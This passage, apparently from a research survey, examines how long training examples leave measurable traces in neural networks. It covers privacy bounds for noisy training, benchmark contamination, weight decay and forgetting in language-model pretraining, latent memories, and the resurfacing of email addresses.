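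If the later examples are random and unknown to the attacker, their variation hides the difference. For the same averaging model, Jagielski and colleagues started two runs from the same estimate, gave one the example $v$ and the other $-v$, and then trained each on $k$ fresh examples from a normal distribution with covariance $\Sigma$. They bounded the Rényi divergence between the possible results, which is zero when nobody can tell two distributions apart and limits how well any membership inference test can do:

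$$D_\alpha \le \frac{2\alpha}{k}\, v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v$$

The order $\alpha$ sets how heavily the divergence counts rare outcomes. The factor $v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v$ measures how unusual $v$ is compared with the other data. In one dimension, it is 1 for a value of one standard deviation and 9 for a value of three. For the more unusual value, the two sets of results are at most 0.6 standard deviations apart after 100 steps. The bound is consistent with the experiments, in which unusual examples take longer to fade.

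The $1/k$ bound covers every learning rate below 0.5, and its worst case is a rate close to zero, so it does not show that forgetting slows down over time. The proof also gives the exact divergence, which falls exponentially at any fixed rate. After ten steps at a rate of 0.1, the divergence is about a twenty-fourth of the bound. This model also forgets unusually well because every new example pulls the whole estimate towards itself. By contrast, the remaining data in the two-example model left one direction untouched, so random sampling from that data would never change the model in that direction.

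### Adding noise on purpose

Earlier work reached a similar result for training that deliberately adds noise. Developers do this to achieve differential privacy, a guarantee that changing one person's record hardly changes the distribution of possible models. Feldman, Mironov and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Amplification by Iteration*, considered two runs whose weights differ by a distance $d$ and which then take the same $n$ training steps, each followed by normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If no step can increase the distance between two sets of weights, then

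$$D_\alpha \le \frac{\alpha d^2}{2\sigma^2 n}$$

The proof divides the distance $d$ into $n$ equal pieces and uses the noise added at each step to hide one piece. Hiding each piece adds $\alpha (d/n)^2 / 2\sigma^2$ to the privacy loss, and the sum over all $n$ pieces is the bound. If training uses each of $n$ records once, the first record loses $1/n$ as much privacy as the last. This holds even if the order of the records is public, but the intermediate models must stay secret.

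The condition on distance holds for smooth convex losses with a suitable learning rate. When the loss is also strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, the steps pull the two runs together. *Privacy Amplification by Mixing and Diffusion Mechanisms* (2019) proves that in this case the protection improves exponentially with the number of steps.

Deep networks generally meet neither condition. Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, extended the method to non-convex losses, provided that the gradient does not change too abruptly and the weights stay within a bounded region. Let $c$ be the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two runs. Their method then replaces $n$ in the bound with

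$$S_n = c^{-2} + c^{-4} + \dots + c^{-2n}$$

Small differences in $c$ have large effects. After 10,000 steps the values are:

| Loss | Example of $c$ | $S_n$ after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | 0.999 | About 245 billion |
| Convex | 1 | 10,000 |
| Non-convex | 1.001 | About 500 |

In the last row, $S_n$ never rises much above 500, however long training continues, because each step may increase the remaining difference as fast as the noise hides it. The bound for an example removed early therefore stops improving at a level above zero. The real trace may still vanish, since the calculation assumes the largest possible increase at every step.

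No such result can cover every non-convex loss. *It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) constructs a loss that encodes all the earlier steps in the final weights, so the finished model leaks as much as the complete sequence of intermediate models. This is compatible with Chien and Li's theorem because Annamalai puts no limit on how abruptly the gradient may change. The losses developers use are not designed to preserve information. Annamalai notes that most tests of ordinary networks trained with noise have detected less leakage from the final model than the theory allows.

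The theory still does not fully match ordinary training. *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (2026) compares the two main lines of analysis and notes that one requires steps that never increase distance, while the other requires smoothness and strong convexity. Most networks in the retention experiments were also trained without added noise and depended on the randomness of the data to hide old examples.

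### Where memories sit in a network

A memory stored in only a few parts of a network might survive updates that affect the network as a whole. Maini, Mozer and colleagues looked for such parts by switching off neurons one at a time, starting with those that mattered most to a given example, until the network changed its answer. In convolutional layers they switched off whole channels, which are groups of neurons that detect the same feature across the image. Changing the answer took an average of 5.1 removals for mislabelled images and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. The removals for mislabelled images also did less damage to the network's accuracy on other examples.

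These neurons were scattered over many layers. Baldock and colleagues had found that predictions for mislabelled images settle only in late layers, and had concluded that memorisation happens there. Maini, Mozer and colleagues tested this by resetting one layer at a time to its random starting weights and retraining it on correctly labelled images only, with all other layers frozen. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, so the other layers must have held enough information to reproduce them. A prediction can therefore settle in late layers even if much of the memory behind it is stored in earlier ones.

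The test is informative only if the wrong labels return. If they do not, the layer may have stored them, or retraining may have found a different solution. On MNIST, retraining one layer restored more than 70 per cent of the wrong labels at first, but fewer than 10 per cent by the end.

Maini, Mozer and colleagues could also choose where the memories formed. They kept some neurons active for every image and assigned each image a few extra ones, active only when that image was in the batch. After training on CIFAR-10, they switched off all the extra neurons:

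| Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled training images (wrong label) | 99.3% | 3.1% |
| Correctly labelled training images | 99.9% | 90.8% |
| Test images | 79.3% | 82.7% |

Many of the correctly labelled images that the network now got wrong were ambiguous or unusual. The design also suggests how a memory could outlast later training. If an image were removed from the training set, its extra neurons would receive gradients only from other images assigned to the same neurons, so most updates would not change them. Ordinary networks separate images much less, since the same neurons serve many images. The study did not remove examples and then continue training the whole network, so it is unclear whether memories that depend on fewer neurons last longer.

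### Traces outside the weights

For a short time, a removed example also continues to affect training through the optimiser. Momentum keeps a running average of past gradients, in which the share of each old gradient falls by a factor $\beta$ at every step. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis give its half-life as

$$h = \frac{\log 0.5}{\log \beta}$$

A gradient's contribution to the momentum average halves in between six and seven steps for $\beta = 0.9$ and in about 690 for $\beta = 0.999$. At $\beta = 0.9$, nine tenths of the total movement caused by an example's last gradient comes after the step that used it, so confidence on a removed example can keep rising briefly. Adam also keeps a running average of squared gradients, usually with a longer half-life, and uses it to set the size of later steps.

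These effects are brief compared with the thousands of steps over which Jagielski and colleagues could detect repeated images, which fits their finding that momentum made no clear difference. Other records of past training can last longer. Some developers release a running average of the weights instead of the latest weights. With a decay factor of 0.9999, this average has a half-life of about 6,900 steps, so a test on the averaged model would partly measure the network as it was thousands of steps earlier. Some training methods also store the network's internal representations of recent images in a queue. If the queue holds $K$ entries and each step adds $B$ new images, a removed image's representation continues to affect the updates for about $K/B$ steps.

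## How long text survives in language-model pretraining

During pretraining, a language model usually trains on a document in a single step, or in a few steps if the collection contains copies, and then only on other text. Pretraining therefore removes almost every example without anyone planning it. Researchers can insert a document at a known step and track how well the model remembers it across checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. They usually measure the time since removal by the number of tokens the model has trained on since the last copy of the document. This is the number of steps since then multiplied by the batch size, which is typically between half a million and four million tokens.

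Two studies from 2022 gave different answers. Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues, in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, found that forgetting slowed down and then levelled off, leaving part of the memory in place, and that larger models forgot less. Jagielski and colleagues found that canaries faded within 10,000 steps in a language model with about 110 million parameters. (Parameter is the usual word for an adjustable weight when people count them.)

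### Benchmark questions in the training data

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) found conditions that produce each of these outcomes. They studied contamination, where questions from a benchmark (a standard test for models) get into the training data, so a model may score well because it remembers the answers. They pooled questions from seven benchmarks, removed near-duplicates and divided the rest into groups with the same mix of benchmarks. They kept one group of 10,000 questions out of training and inserted the others at random positions in the training data, with 4, 12, 32 or 144 copies of each question.

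The held-out questions replace a control model. Because they are similar to the questions the model trained on, the difference in accuracy between the two groups estimates the average effect of having trained on a question. It does not show which individual questions the model remembers.

More copies and larger models both increased this difference. A model with 350 million parameters, trained on 7 billion tokens, scored 11 percentage points higher on questions with 4 copies than on held-out ones, and 51 points higher on questions with 144 copies. With the same amount of training text, 4 copies added 5 points in a model with 124 million parameters and 20 points in one with 1.6 billion.

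More training data reduced the difference. Bordt and colleagues count data in multiples of the "Chinchilla" amount, about 20 tokens per parameter, which an earlier study of that name found to be compute-optimal. This is 2.5 billion tokens for the 124-million-parameter model. At twice the Chinchilla amount, 12 copies added 18 points, but at 15 times the Chinchilla amount, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Many recent models train on far more than the Chinchilla amount. OLMo-7B, a predecessor of OLMo 2, used 17.5 times that amount.

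To see whether forgetting was the cause, Bordt and colleagues retrained the 124-million-parameter model, inserting all the copies between one and two times the Chinchilla amount and using only clean text afterward. At three times the amount, at least 2.5 billion tokens after the last copy, the model still scored higher on all four groups than on the held-out questions. At seven times, after at least 12.4 billion tokens, this advantage had disappeared, even for questions with 144 copies. However, accuracy is a fairly insensitive test. In the ImageNet experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, a membership inference attack could still detect the images after accuracy had stopped falling.

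In another run, the model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens after the contamination, instead of on new text, and the difference in loss between contaminated and held-out questions levelled off above zero. Bordt and colleagues think this explains why earlier studies, many of which used the same training set for several epochs, found memories that never faded completely. The result also fits the account of interference in the previous section, since text that a model has already fitted produces small gradients and overwrites little.

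They then tested OLMo-7B, which has 6.9 billion parameters. Starting from a saved checkpoint, they inserted the questions of four benchmarks into its pretraining data four times each, and accuracy rose by 17 points on average. After 25,000 more steps, or about 105 billion tokens, 87 per cent of that rise had disappeared. Two of the benchmarks no longer showed a significant effect, and about 2 points remained on each of the other two.

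The one-billion-parameter version of OLMo forgot the questions sooner than the larger model. Bordt and colleagues stretched its forgetting curve by a factor of 5.9, the ratio of the two models' sizes, and the stretched curve closely matched the larger model's. This suggests that a model with twice as many parameters needs twice as many tokens to forget the same text, but two models are weak evidence for a general rule.

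### Cumulative weight decay

Repeating the largest training runs to measure forgetting would be far too expensive, so Bordt and colleagues looked for a way to estimate it from the training settings. Most language models train with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser that applies weight decay as a separate operation. If $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$, $\lambda$ the strength of the decay and $u_t$ the rescaled gradient, the weights change as follows:

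$$w_t = (1-\eta_t\lambda)\,w_{t-1} - \eta_t u_t$$

Substituting the same formula for $w_{t-1}$, then for $w_{t-2}$, and so on back to the start gives

$$w_T = D_{0,T}\,w_0 - \sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{t,T}\,\eta_t u_t, \qquad D_{t,T} = \prod_{i=t+1}^{T}(1-\eta_i\lambda)$$

The final weights are therefore a sum of the starting weights and all the updates, each shrunk by the weight decay that came after it. The factor $D_{t,T}$ is the cumulative weight decay. Because $1-x$ is never larger than $e^{-x}$,

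$$D_{t,T} \le \exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_{i=t+1}^{T}\eta_i\Big)$$

With an average learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, an update shrinks to 1 per cent of its original size in about 150,000 steps. Anyone who knows the learning-rate schedule and the weight decay can calculate this without access to the model or its data.

When $D_{t,T}$ is close to zero, the update from a document is no longer part of the weights. The document could still have an influence, because its update changed the weights at which the model computed all later gradients. In the clustering example by Jagielski and colleagues, a single data point had a permanent effect in this way. The formula alone therefore does not prove that a model has forgotten anything.

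Bordt and colleagues tested the connection by continuing to train the contaminated 124-million-parameter model with four weight decay strengths between 0.1 and 50. Stronger decay made the model forget much faster. In all four runs, the loss difference on the questions with 144 copies shrank faster than the cumulative weight decay, which was therefore an upper limit on how much of the memory remained. Models also forgot without weight decay, presumably because new updates interfere with old ones.

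They applied this limit to two large models. In OLMo-7B, the updates from the first 40 per cent of training had decayed to almost nothing by the end. In Meta's Llama 3 405B, the same was true of the first 10 per cent, or about 1.5 trillion of its 15 trillion training tokens. The Llama figure assumes that Meta used a weight decay of 0.1. They concluded that both models have probably forgotten the data from those periods.

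The estimate does not imply that Llama 3 405B remembers the other 90 per cent. In the 124-million-parameter model's run, the advantage on contaminated questions vanished long before the end, although even the starting weights had not fully decayed when training ended. The estimate also assumes that a relationship observed in a model about 3,000 times smaller holds for Llama 3 405B. Bordt and colleagues warn that random strings and personal identifiers may behave differently from benchmark questions.

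Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, tested the role of weight decay in many more models. They measured the loss of finished models, with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters, on each model's own training batches, in the order they were used in training. All batches came from the same mix of text, so a lower loss at some point in the sequence means the model retained more from that part of training.

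Across 600 of these curves, the shape depended mainly on the learning-rate schedule and on the fraction of the run over which weight decay averages the updates ($1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps divided by the total number of steps). A model with 3.3 billion parameters had almost the same curve as one with 111 million when this fraction and the number of tokens per parameter matched. Changing Adam's momentum settings made little difference.

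Weight decay alone predicted too much retention of early data. In one experiment, the learning rate rose and fell several times during training. Each rise should have left a dip in the loss curve, but the early dips were much shallower than the calculation predicted. Bergsma and colleagues got a better fit with

$$\hat{L}(s) = 1 - c(s)^p\, s^m$$

where $s$ is the fraction of training completed when the model trained on the batch, and $c(s)$ is the share of the final weights that comes from updates at that point. The exponents $p$ and $m$ are fitted to the data. The factor $s^m$ reduces the effect of early batches. Their explanation is that the rest of the model changes so much that an early update, even where it survives in the weights, no longer lowers the loss on the batch that produced it. This agrees with the finding that forgetting is faster than cumulative weight decay.

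### Diluting text and placing it early

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained a set of open models to study memorisation. They inserted book passages, news-like Wikipedia articles, biographies, chats and test questions into ordinary web text, after removing any web documents that already matched them. They randomly assigned each inserted text to 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies (some smaller sets of texts used fewer levels). Together, the copies made up 0.08 per cent of the smaller training set.

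The main models have 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Each has a counterpart trained without the insertions. The two controls are similar texts that were not inserted, tested on the same model, and the inserted texts themselves, tested on the counterpart.

The inserted texts were identical in the short and long runs, so the long run diluted them fivefold. On nearly all tests, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less at a given number of copies than the one trained on 100 billion. Dilution puts more other text both between the copies and after the last one, and the comparison cannot separate these two effects. At the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised more than the 1-billion-parameter model.

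Wei and colleagues also trained six 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, inserting the texts only during one half or one quarter of training. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorised even those with 256 copies, at least 75 billion tokens after the last copy. Tests on intermediate checkpoints confirmed that models forgot the texts once the copies stopped. When the texts appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorised more of them than when the same copies were spread over the whole run.

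Whether a passage counts as memorised depends on the test. One 8-billion-parameter model's loss showed clear memorisation of Wikipedia passages with four copies, but a test of whether the model could continue a passage word for word detected nothing until there were 16 copies.

Wei and colleagues advise developers to dilute sensitive data in a larger training set and to place it early in training. Early placement helps only if enough training follows, at a high enough learning rate, to overwrite the text. In the fine-tuning experiments by Schwarzschild and colleagues, canaries from the first fifth of training had the highest exposure when the learning rate declined towards zero.

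Bergsma and colleagues found that when the learning rate fell steadily to zero, models best remembered text from slightly before the end of training. The final quarter of a run includes many steps before the very end, which may be why it was the riskiest period in the *Hubble* experiments.

An earlier study, *Pythia* (2023), found that order hardly mattered. It introduced a family of open models trained on the same text in the same order, and counted how many sequences in each part of the training data a model could reproduce exactly. The counts varied about as much as they would by chance, with no clear trend from early to late in training. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes how later work with better methods overturned this result. The text that models reproduce exactly is mostly text with many copies, and those copies are scattered throughout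 training, which may have hidden the effect of order.

A later study, *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024), measured log probability instead. It took the rise in the log probability of training text between the checkpoint before the model trained on it and a later checkpoint, then subtracted the rise for held-out text over the same period. If the training text gained 5 units and the held-out text 4, memorisation accounts for 1 unit. This method needs no second model, but it assumes that both sets of text would have improved equally if the model had not trained on the first set. It also gives averages for groups of text, not results for single documents.

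With this method, Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters showed the largest remaining gain on text from the end of the first pass over the data. For many earlier parts, the gain was too small to detect. Averaged over all parts, the gain levelled off about 25,000 steps, or 52 billion tokens, after the model had trained on the text. It levelled off higher in larger models, and the smallest model had no measurable gain left. Another test, in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), could still detect the order of the training data after 70,000 further steps.

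Lesci and colleagues may have found this levelling off, rather than the complete forgetting that Bordt and colleagues reported, because they used a more sensitive measure. An average over thousands of sequences can detect a gain far too small to change any answer. The Pythia models were also training on new text, but their declining learning rate would also have slowed the forgetting.

### How invented facts fade

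Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked forgetting step by step. With GPT-4's help, they wrote 120 passages about things that do not exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They then resumed OLMo's pretraining from saved checkpoints with these passages added to the data. The model trained on 40 of the passages once, on another 40 ten times in identical form, and on the last 40 in ten different wordings, with 100 training steps between repetitions.

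Their tests measured the log probability of the last few words of a sentence. Some sentences came directly from a passage, some were paraphrases, and some required combining facts from several sentences. The log probability rose soon after each insertion and then fell again. After the last insertion, they continued ordinary pretraining and tracked the share of the gain that remained:

$$R(t) = \frac{\ell_t - \ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\text{peak}} - \ell_{\text{before}}}$$

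Here $\ell_{\text{before}}$ is the log probability before the first insertion, $\ell_{\text{peak}}$ is its highest value shortly after the last insertion, and $\ell_t$ is its value $t$ steps after that peak. There is no control model, so any general improvement at predicting such sentences also counts as retention.

This share fell along a nearly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of time:

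$$R(t_2) \approx R(t_1) - a\,\log_{10}\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

For sentences from the identical passages, $a$ was 0.25 in the 7-billion-parameter model after 500 billion tokens of pretraining. The model therefore lost a quarter of the original gain with each tenfold increase in time, as much between steps 10 and 100 as it would between steps 1,000 and 10,000. This is a logarithmic decline, although Chang and colleagues call it a power law. Unlike a power law, it reaches zero at a definite time.

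Chang and colleagues' line reaches zero after about 105 billion tokens. They observed only 1,500 steps, or 6.3 billion tokens, so most of this is extrapolation. The OLMo-7B experiment by Bordt and colleagues offers a rough check over a longer period. For a checkpoint at 1.5 trillion tokens, where forgetting was slower because the learning rate was lower, the line predicts that 11 per cent of the gain will remain after 25,000 steps. Bordt and colleagues found that 13 per cent of the accuracy gain remained after the same number of steps. The agreement is partly luck, because one study measured log probability and the other accuracy, but it suggests that the line is not badly wrong when extended this far.

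The model forgot passages more slowly when their wording varied. Identical passages produced a larger gain at first, but by 1,000 steps after the last insertion, the model had retained about as much from the paraphrased ones.

Smaller batches appeared to speed up forgetting, though much less when measured in training steps than in tokens. With 128 sequences per batch instead of 2,048, the line for the 500-billion-token checkpoint reached zero after 2.8 billion tokens instead of 105 billion, or about 11,000 steps instead of 25,000. The difference is larger in tokens because the smaller batches need 16 times as many steps to get through the same text, and each step changes the weights.

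Chang and colleagues suggest that this decay explains why language models struggle with obscure facts. Gains from repeated exposure accumulate until the model can state a fact, but only if the fact reappears before the previous gain has faded. When the interval is too long, each gain disappears before the next, however long training continues. They did not test such long intervals directly.

### Repetition and rare text

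Gains do accumulate when a document appears several times in a single run. In the OLMo 2 experiment by Banaei and colleagues, a single insertion raised the log probability of scientific papers by 0.023 nats per token, while 8 insertions raised it by 0.159 and 32 by 0.726. The gain is roughly proportional to the number of copies, as if the effects of separate copies added up. Repetition also made individual papers much easier to identify. A test that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the papers left out detected 6 per cent of those inserted once and 79 per cent of those inserted 8 times.

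However, some text survives with hardly any repetition. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) investigated why in Pythia, in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. Among sequences that the finished model could reproduce word for word, they compared those that occurred more than five times in the training data with those that occurred five times or fewer. At many checkpoints, they simulated a training step and calculated whether the update from other text would raise or lower the loss on each sequence.

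Training on other text tended to raise the loss on the frequently repeated sequences from early in training onwards. The model kept forgetting part of what it had learned about them and relearning it from further copies. Other text had an average effect close to zero on the loss for the rare sequences, so the model could remember them without further copies. In terms of the two-weight model in the previous section, the gradients of the rare sequences were nearly at right angles to the updates from other data.

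Eichin and colleagues chose sequences that the finished model had memorised, so this result describes only the rare sequences that lasted and excludes any that other text had overwritten. They also used only 32 sequences of each kind per model. Some apparently rare sequences may not be memories at all. Biderman and colleagues note that what looks like memorisation after a single exposure is often standard wording that a model can reconstruct from other documents.

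Studies disagree about whether larger models memorise faster. Eichin and colleagues found that larger Pythia models forget less, but did not find that they memorise faster. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that larger models memorise sequences earlier in training, even when the data has no statistical structure to learn. The first result comes from natural English and the second from artificial sequences.

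### Tokens since the last copy

The following table orders the main measurements by the number of tokens since the last copy. The figures for Chang and colleagues come from the line they fitted for the checkpoint at 500 billion tokens.

| Study | Model | Copies | Tokens since last copy | Tokens per parameter | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bordt and colleagues | 124 million | 4 to 144 | At least 2.5 billion | 20 | Higher accuracy for all groups |
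| Chang and colleagues | OLMo-7B | 10 | 6.3 billion | 0.9 | About 30% of the log-probability gain |
| Bordt and colleagues | 124 million | 4 to 144 | At least 12.4 billion | 100 | No difference in accuracy |
| Banaei and colleagues | OLMo 2 1B | 1 | 25 to 34 billion | 25 to 34 | At most 19% of the log-probability gain |
| Lesci and colleagues | Pythia 12B | 1 | 52 billion | 4 | A small log-probability gain, no longer shrinking |
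| Wei and colleagues | 1 billion | Up to 256 | At least 75 billion | 75 | No memorisation on their tests |
| Bordt and colleagues | OLMo-7B | 4 | About 105 billion | 15 | 13% of the accuracy gain |

The number of later training tokens per parameter orders the results better than the number of tokens alone. The 124-million-parameter model had lost its whole advantage after about 12 billion tokens, while OLMo-7B still had some left after 105 billion. The two results with no retention are at 75 and 100 tokens per parameter, and every result below 35 shows some. But in the extrapolations by Chang and colleagues, retention time does not grow in strict proportion to model size. For the checkpoints at about 500 billion tokens, their 1-billion-parameter model would lose its memory of the identical passages after about 40 billion more tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model would take 2.6 times as long,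 although it has 5.9 times as many parameters.

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the studies measured the starting point at different times. Chang and colleagues tested the model after every step, so they could catch the peak. Banaei and colleagues had one checkpoint every 1,000 steps, so their first measurement came on average 495 steps after the insertion. By then, on the line for OLMo-7B, more than half of the gain would have been lost. Their figures of 68 per cent retained after 1,000 to 2,000 steps, 39 per cent after 4,000 to 6,000 and 19 per cent after 12,000 to 16,000 are therefore shares of a gain that had already fallen from its peak.

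The learning rate also differed, both when the models trained on the text and afterwards. Banaei and colleagues used the last stage of training, in which the rate fell to zero, whereas Chang and colleagues started from checkpoints in the middle of pretraining. Training on the same number of tokens can therefore change the weights by very different amounts. None of these experiments measured a model with more than 12 billion parameters, so the only figure for models the size of Llama 3 405B is the estimate from cumulative weight decay.

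## Traces that remain when the model no longer reproduces the example

A language model that can no longer continue a passage word for word may still carry a trace of it. Researchers usually test this with greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token, so a passage counts as memorised only if every one of its tokens is the most probable at its position. Suppose the model gives the right token a probability near 1 at 31 of 32 positions, and at the remaining position gives it 0.48, against 0.46 for another token. If later training lowers 0.48 to 0.45, the model outputs the other token and may go on to produce different text. Yet its loss on the passage has risen by only about 0.002 nats per token. A similarly small rise in that probability can bring the passage back, even if the model never trains on another copy.

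### Text that comes and goes

Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, looked for such returns in two open models, Pythia-1B and Amber-7B. They took sequences from early in pretraining that occurred only once and that a compression program could shrink by no more than a fifth. This excluded lists of numbers and other repetitive text, which models memorise easily. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of a sequence and compared its continuation with the true next 64. They measured the difference by edit distance, the smallest number of tokens that must be changed, added or removed to turn one text into the other. It ranges from 0, for perfect recall, to 64. They tested Pythia-1B at 12 checkpoints between steps 10,000 and 43,000.

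The distances rose and fell equally often from checkpoint to checkpoint, with no overall trend, so sequences reappeared in the output about as often as they disappeared. Duan and colleagues conclude that models keep many memories of text they trained on only once, and call a memory "latent" while it is missing from the output.

They also tried to recover latent memories by changing the model's weights. They chose sequences that Pythia-1B continued badly at step 10,000 (distance above 50) but well at some point in the next 10,000 steps (distance below 10). They then added a small random amount to every weight of the step-10,000 model, repeated this 200 times and kept the best continuation of each sequence. This recovered many of the chosen sequences, but not those that the model never reproduced in this period or had not yet trained on. Sampling 200 random continuations from the unaltered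 model did not reliably recover the latent sequences, but its loss on them was already much lower than on the others.

The evidence that these memories come from a single exposure is weaker. Duan and colleagues counted a text as a repeat only if it shared at least 30 consecutive tokens with the original. Standard wording with a small change every few words can therefore occur thousands of times without being counted. Two of the examples they print look like such text. One is an automated chat-room reply that directs Spanish speakers to another channel. At later checkpoints, the model added an instruction to type a "join" command that is not in the true reply, so it had presumably learned other versions of the message. The other is a blog's disclaimer. The model continued the general legal wording correctly but invented the next sentence, which in the original is about that particular blog.

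The researchers chose the latent sequences because the model later reproduced them, but they did not choose the unseen sequences that way. The comparison between the two therefore does not rule out that the model would have produced some latent sequences after a little noise even if it had not trained on those copies. This might happen with a disclaimer that the model was about to learn from other blogs.

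The flat average also does not show that memories last, because most sequences were never memorised and they dominate the average. Much of the forgetting may also have happened before the first test. According to the line that Chang and colleagues fitted for OLMo-7B, a text loses more than four fifths of its gain within 5,000 steps. The last test came at step 43,000 of 143,000, so the tests do not cover most of the run. Duan and colleagues also infer that training somehow stabilises the memories, because the spread of the distances did not grow, whereas random drift would have increased it. But the distances are confined between 0 and 64, so their spread could not keep growing even under random drift.

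Leybzon and Kervadec (2024), in *Learning, Forgetting, Remembering*, found that forgotten sequences returned even more often in OLMo-7B. They tested the openings of about 1.2 million documents at 112 checkpoints and required the model to reproduce 32 tokens exactly. The final model reproduced 2.2 per cent of the sequences. Three quarters of the way through training, the model reproduced 4,722 sequences that it had missed at the previous checkpoint, only 129 of which it had never reproduced before. At the next checkpoint it missed 4,538 sequences that it had just reproduced, but it later reproduced all but 102 of them again.

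Many of these sequences are probably not memories of one document either. Half of those the final model reproduced had first appeared in its output within the first 6 per cent of training, when it had trained on less than a tenth of the data. If the data was well shuffled, the model had not yet reached most of these documents, so it must have learned the text from other copies or predicted it from similar wording. Whatever the source, the output of one checkpoint is a poor guide to what the model may reproduce a few thousand steps later.

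### Facts that training hides

In one controlled case, researchers can explain why a memory returned. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, until it could recall every fact. They then trained it only on new people, whose biographies overlapped with set B but not with set A. Recall of A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It partly recovered as the model learned them, even though set A never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined for good.

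A much simpler model, which links a key for each person to an answer, behaved the same way. All the keys have a component in common, whose strength is $\alpha$. Training on new facts therefore moves the internal representation $h_a$ of every old fact in the same direction, at a rate of approximately

$$\dot{h}_a = -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}$$

where $\bar{\delta}$ is the average gradient of the loss with respect to the new facts' representations. All the new answers came from one half of the vocabulary, so this shift favoured that half for every person. The answers to A, which were in the other half, lost out. Most of them still ranked first within their own half, which means that the facts were hidden and not erased.

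The shift later reversed because of a normalisation layer, which rescales every representation to the same length. A large common shift therefore shrinks the part that distinguishes one person from another, which the model needs to get the new facts right. When Palit and colleagues removed the common shift from the simple model's weights, recall of A returned almost completely. Changes specific to each old fact built up more slowly and caused the final decline.

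This explanation applies only when the new data pushes all the answers the same way. When the new biographies overlapped with both A and B, recall of both sets declined steadily, with no collapse or recovery. Shuffled pretraining text doesn't push answers in one consistent direction, so this mechanism probably does not explain why Pythia and OLMo stop reproducing some sequences and later reproduce them again.

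### Email addresses that surface later

Later data can also bring out an earlier example by resembling it. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*, fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on Wikipedia text with real email addresses added. Each address appeared once. After every tenth of training, they gave the model 25,000 short pieces of web text as prompts and recorded which of the addresses it produced. They distinguish four kinds of result:

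| Kind | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Immediate | Produces the address at the first checkpoint after training on it |
| Retained | Produces it again at the next checkpoint |
| Forgotten | Produces it at one checkpoint but not at the next |
| Assisted | Fails to produce it at first but does so at a later checkpoint |

Assisted memorisation made up as much as a third of the total, and late in training it was more common than immediate memorisation. The model also forgot addresses throughout training, but it reproduced some of them again when later text contained parts of the address. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B behaved similarly.

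To test whether the assisted addresses would have surfaced anyway, Borkar and colleagues took four of them and repeated the intervening training with different text, seven times for each address. The addresses surfaced in only 36 per cent of these trials. The researchers then took 177 assisted addresses from five training runs and repeated the stretch of training in which each had surfaced, leaving out all text that contained the names in the address. Only 10 of them surfaced. If the 36 per cent is typical, about 63 would have surfaced with different text alone, so the names themselves evidently matter.

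It is less clear how much training once on each address helped the model produce it later. The researchers checked that the original models did not produce the addresses before fine-tuning. But a model that trained only on the later text might also produce some of them by joining a common name to a common domain. Only a comparison with such a control model could distinguish remembered addresses from guessed ones.

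Adding other people's addresses also made existing ones easier to extract. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned ten models on growing sets of addresses, each set containing all the smaller ones. They generated text by sampling from the 40 most likely tokens at each step. The model trained on half of the addresses produced 57 of them, and the model trained on all of them produced 283. The number of extracted addresses that belonged to the smallest set rose more than sevenfold when the training data also included the other 90 per cent.

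The researchers removed from the training data every address that a model had produced, then fine-tuned a new model from the same starting point. Given the same prompts, the new model produced addresses that the old one had not. After four such rounds, no more appeared. Removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Retraining on the unchanged data exposed fewer, so chance differences between runs do not explain the effect. Each new model started afresh, so this is not forgetting. But the newly exposed addresses already had a low loss in the original model, close to that of the addresses it did produce. Tests of the output alone had not shown this.

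### Training order in the probabilities

A far weaker trace lasts much longer than any of these memories. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, by Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, presents a test of whether one language model derives from another. The test relies on models giving slightly higher probabilities to text they saw later in training.

For each training text $x_i$, the researchers take the log probability that the model assigns to it and subtract the log probability from a reference model that trained independently. They then compute the rank correlation between these differences and the steps $t_i$ at which the original model trained on the texts:

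$$\phi = \rho\big(\{\log \mu(x_i) - \log \mu_0(x_i)\},\ \{t_i\}\big)$$

Here $\mu$ is the model under test and $\mu_0$ is the reference model. A positive value means that $\mu$ tends to assign later texts higher probabilities than would be expected from $\mu_0$.

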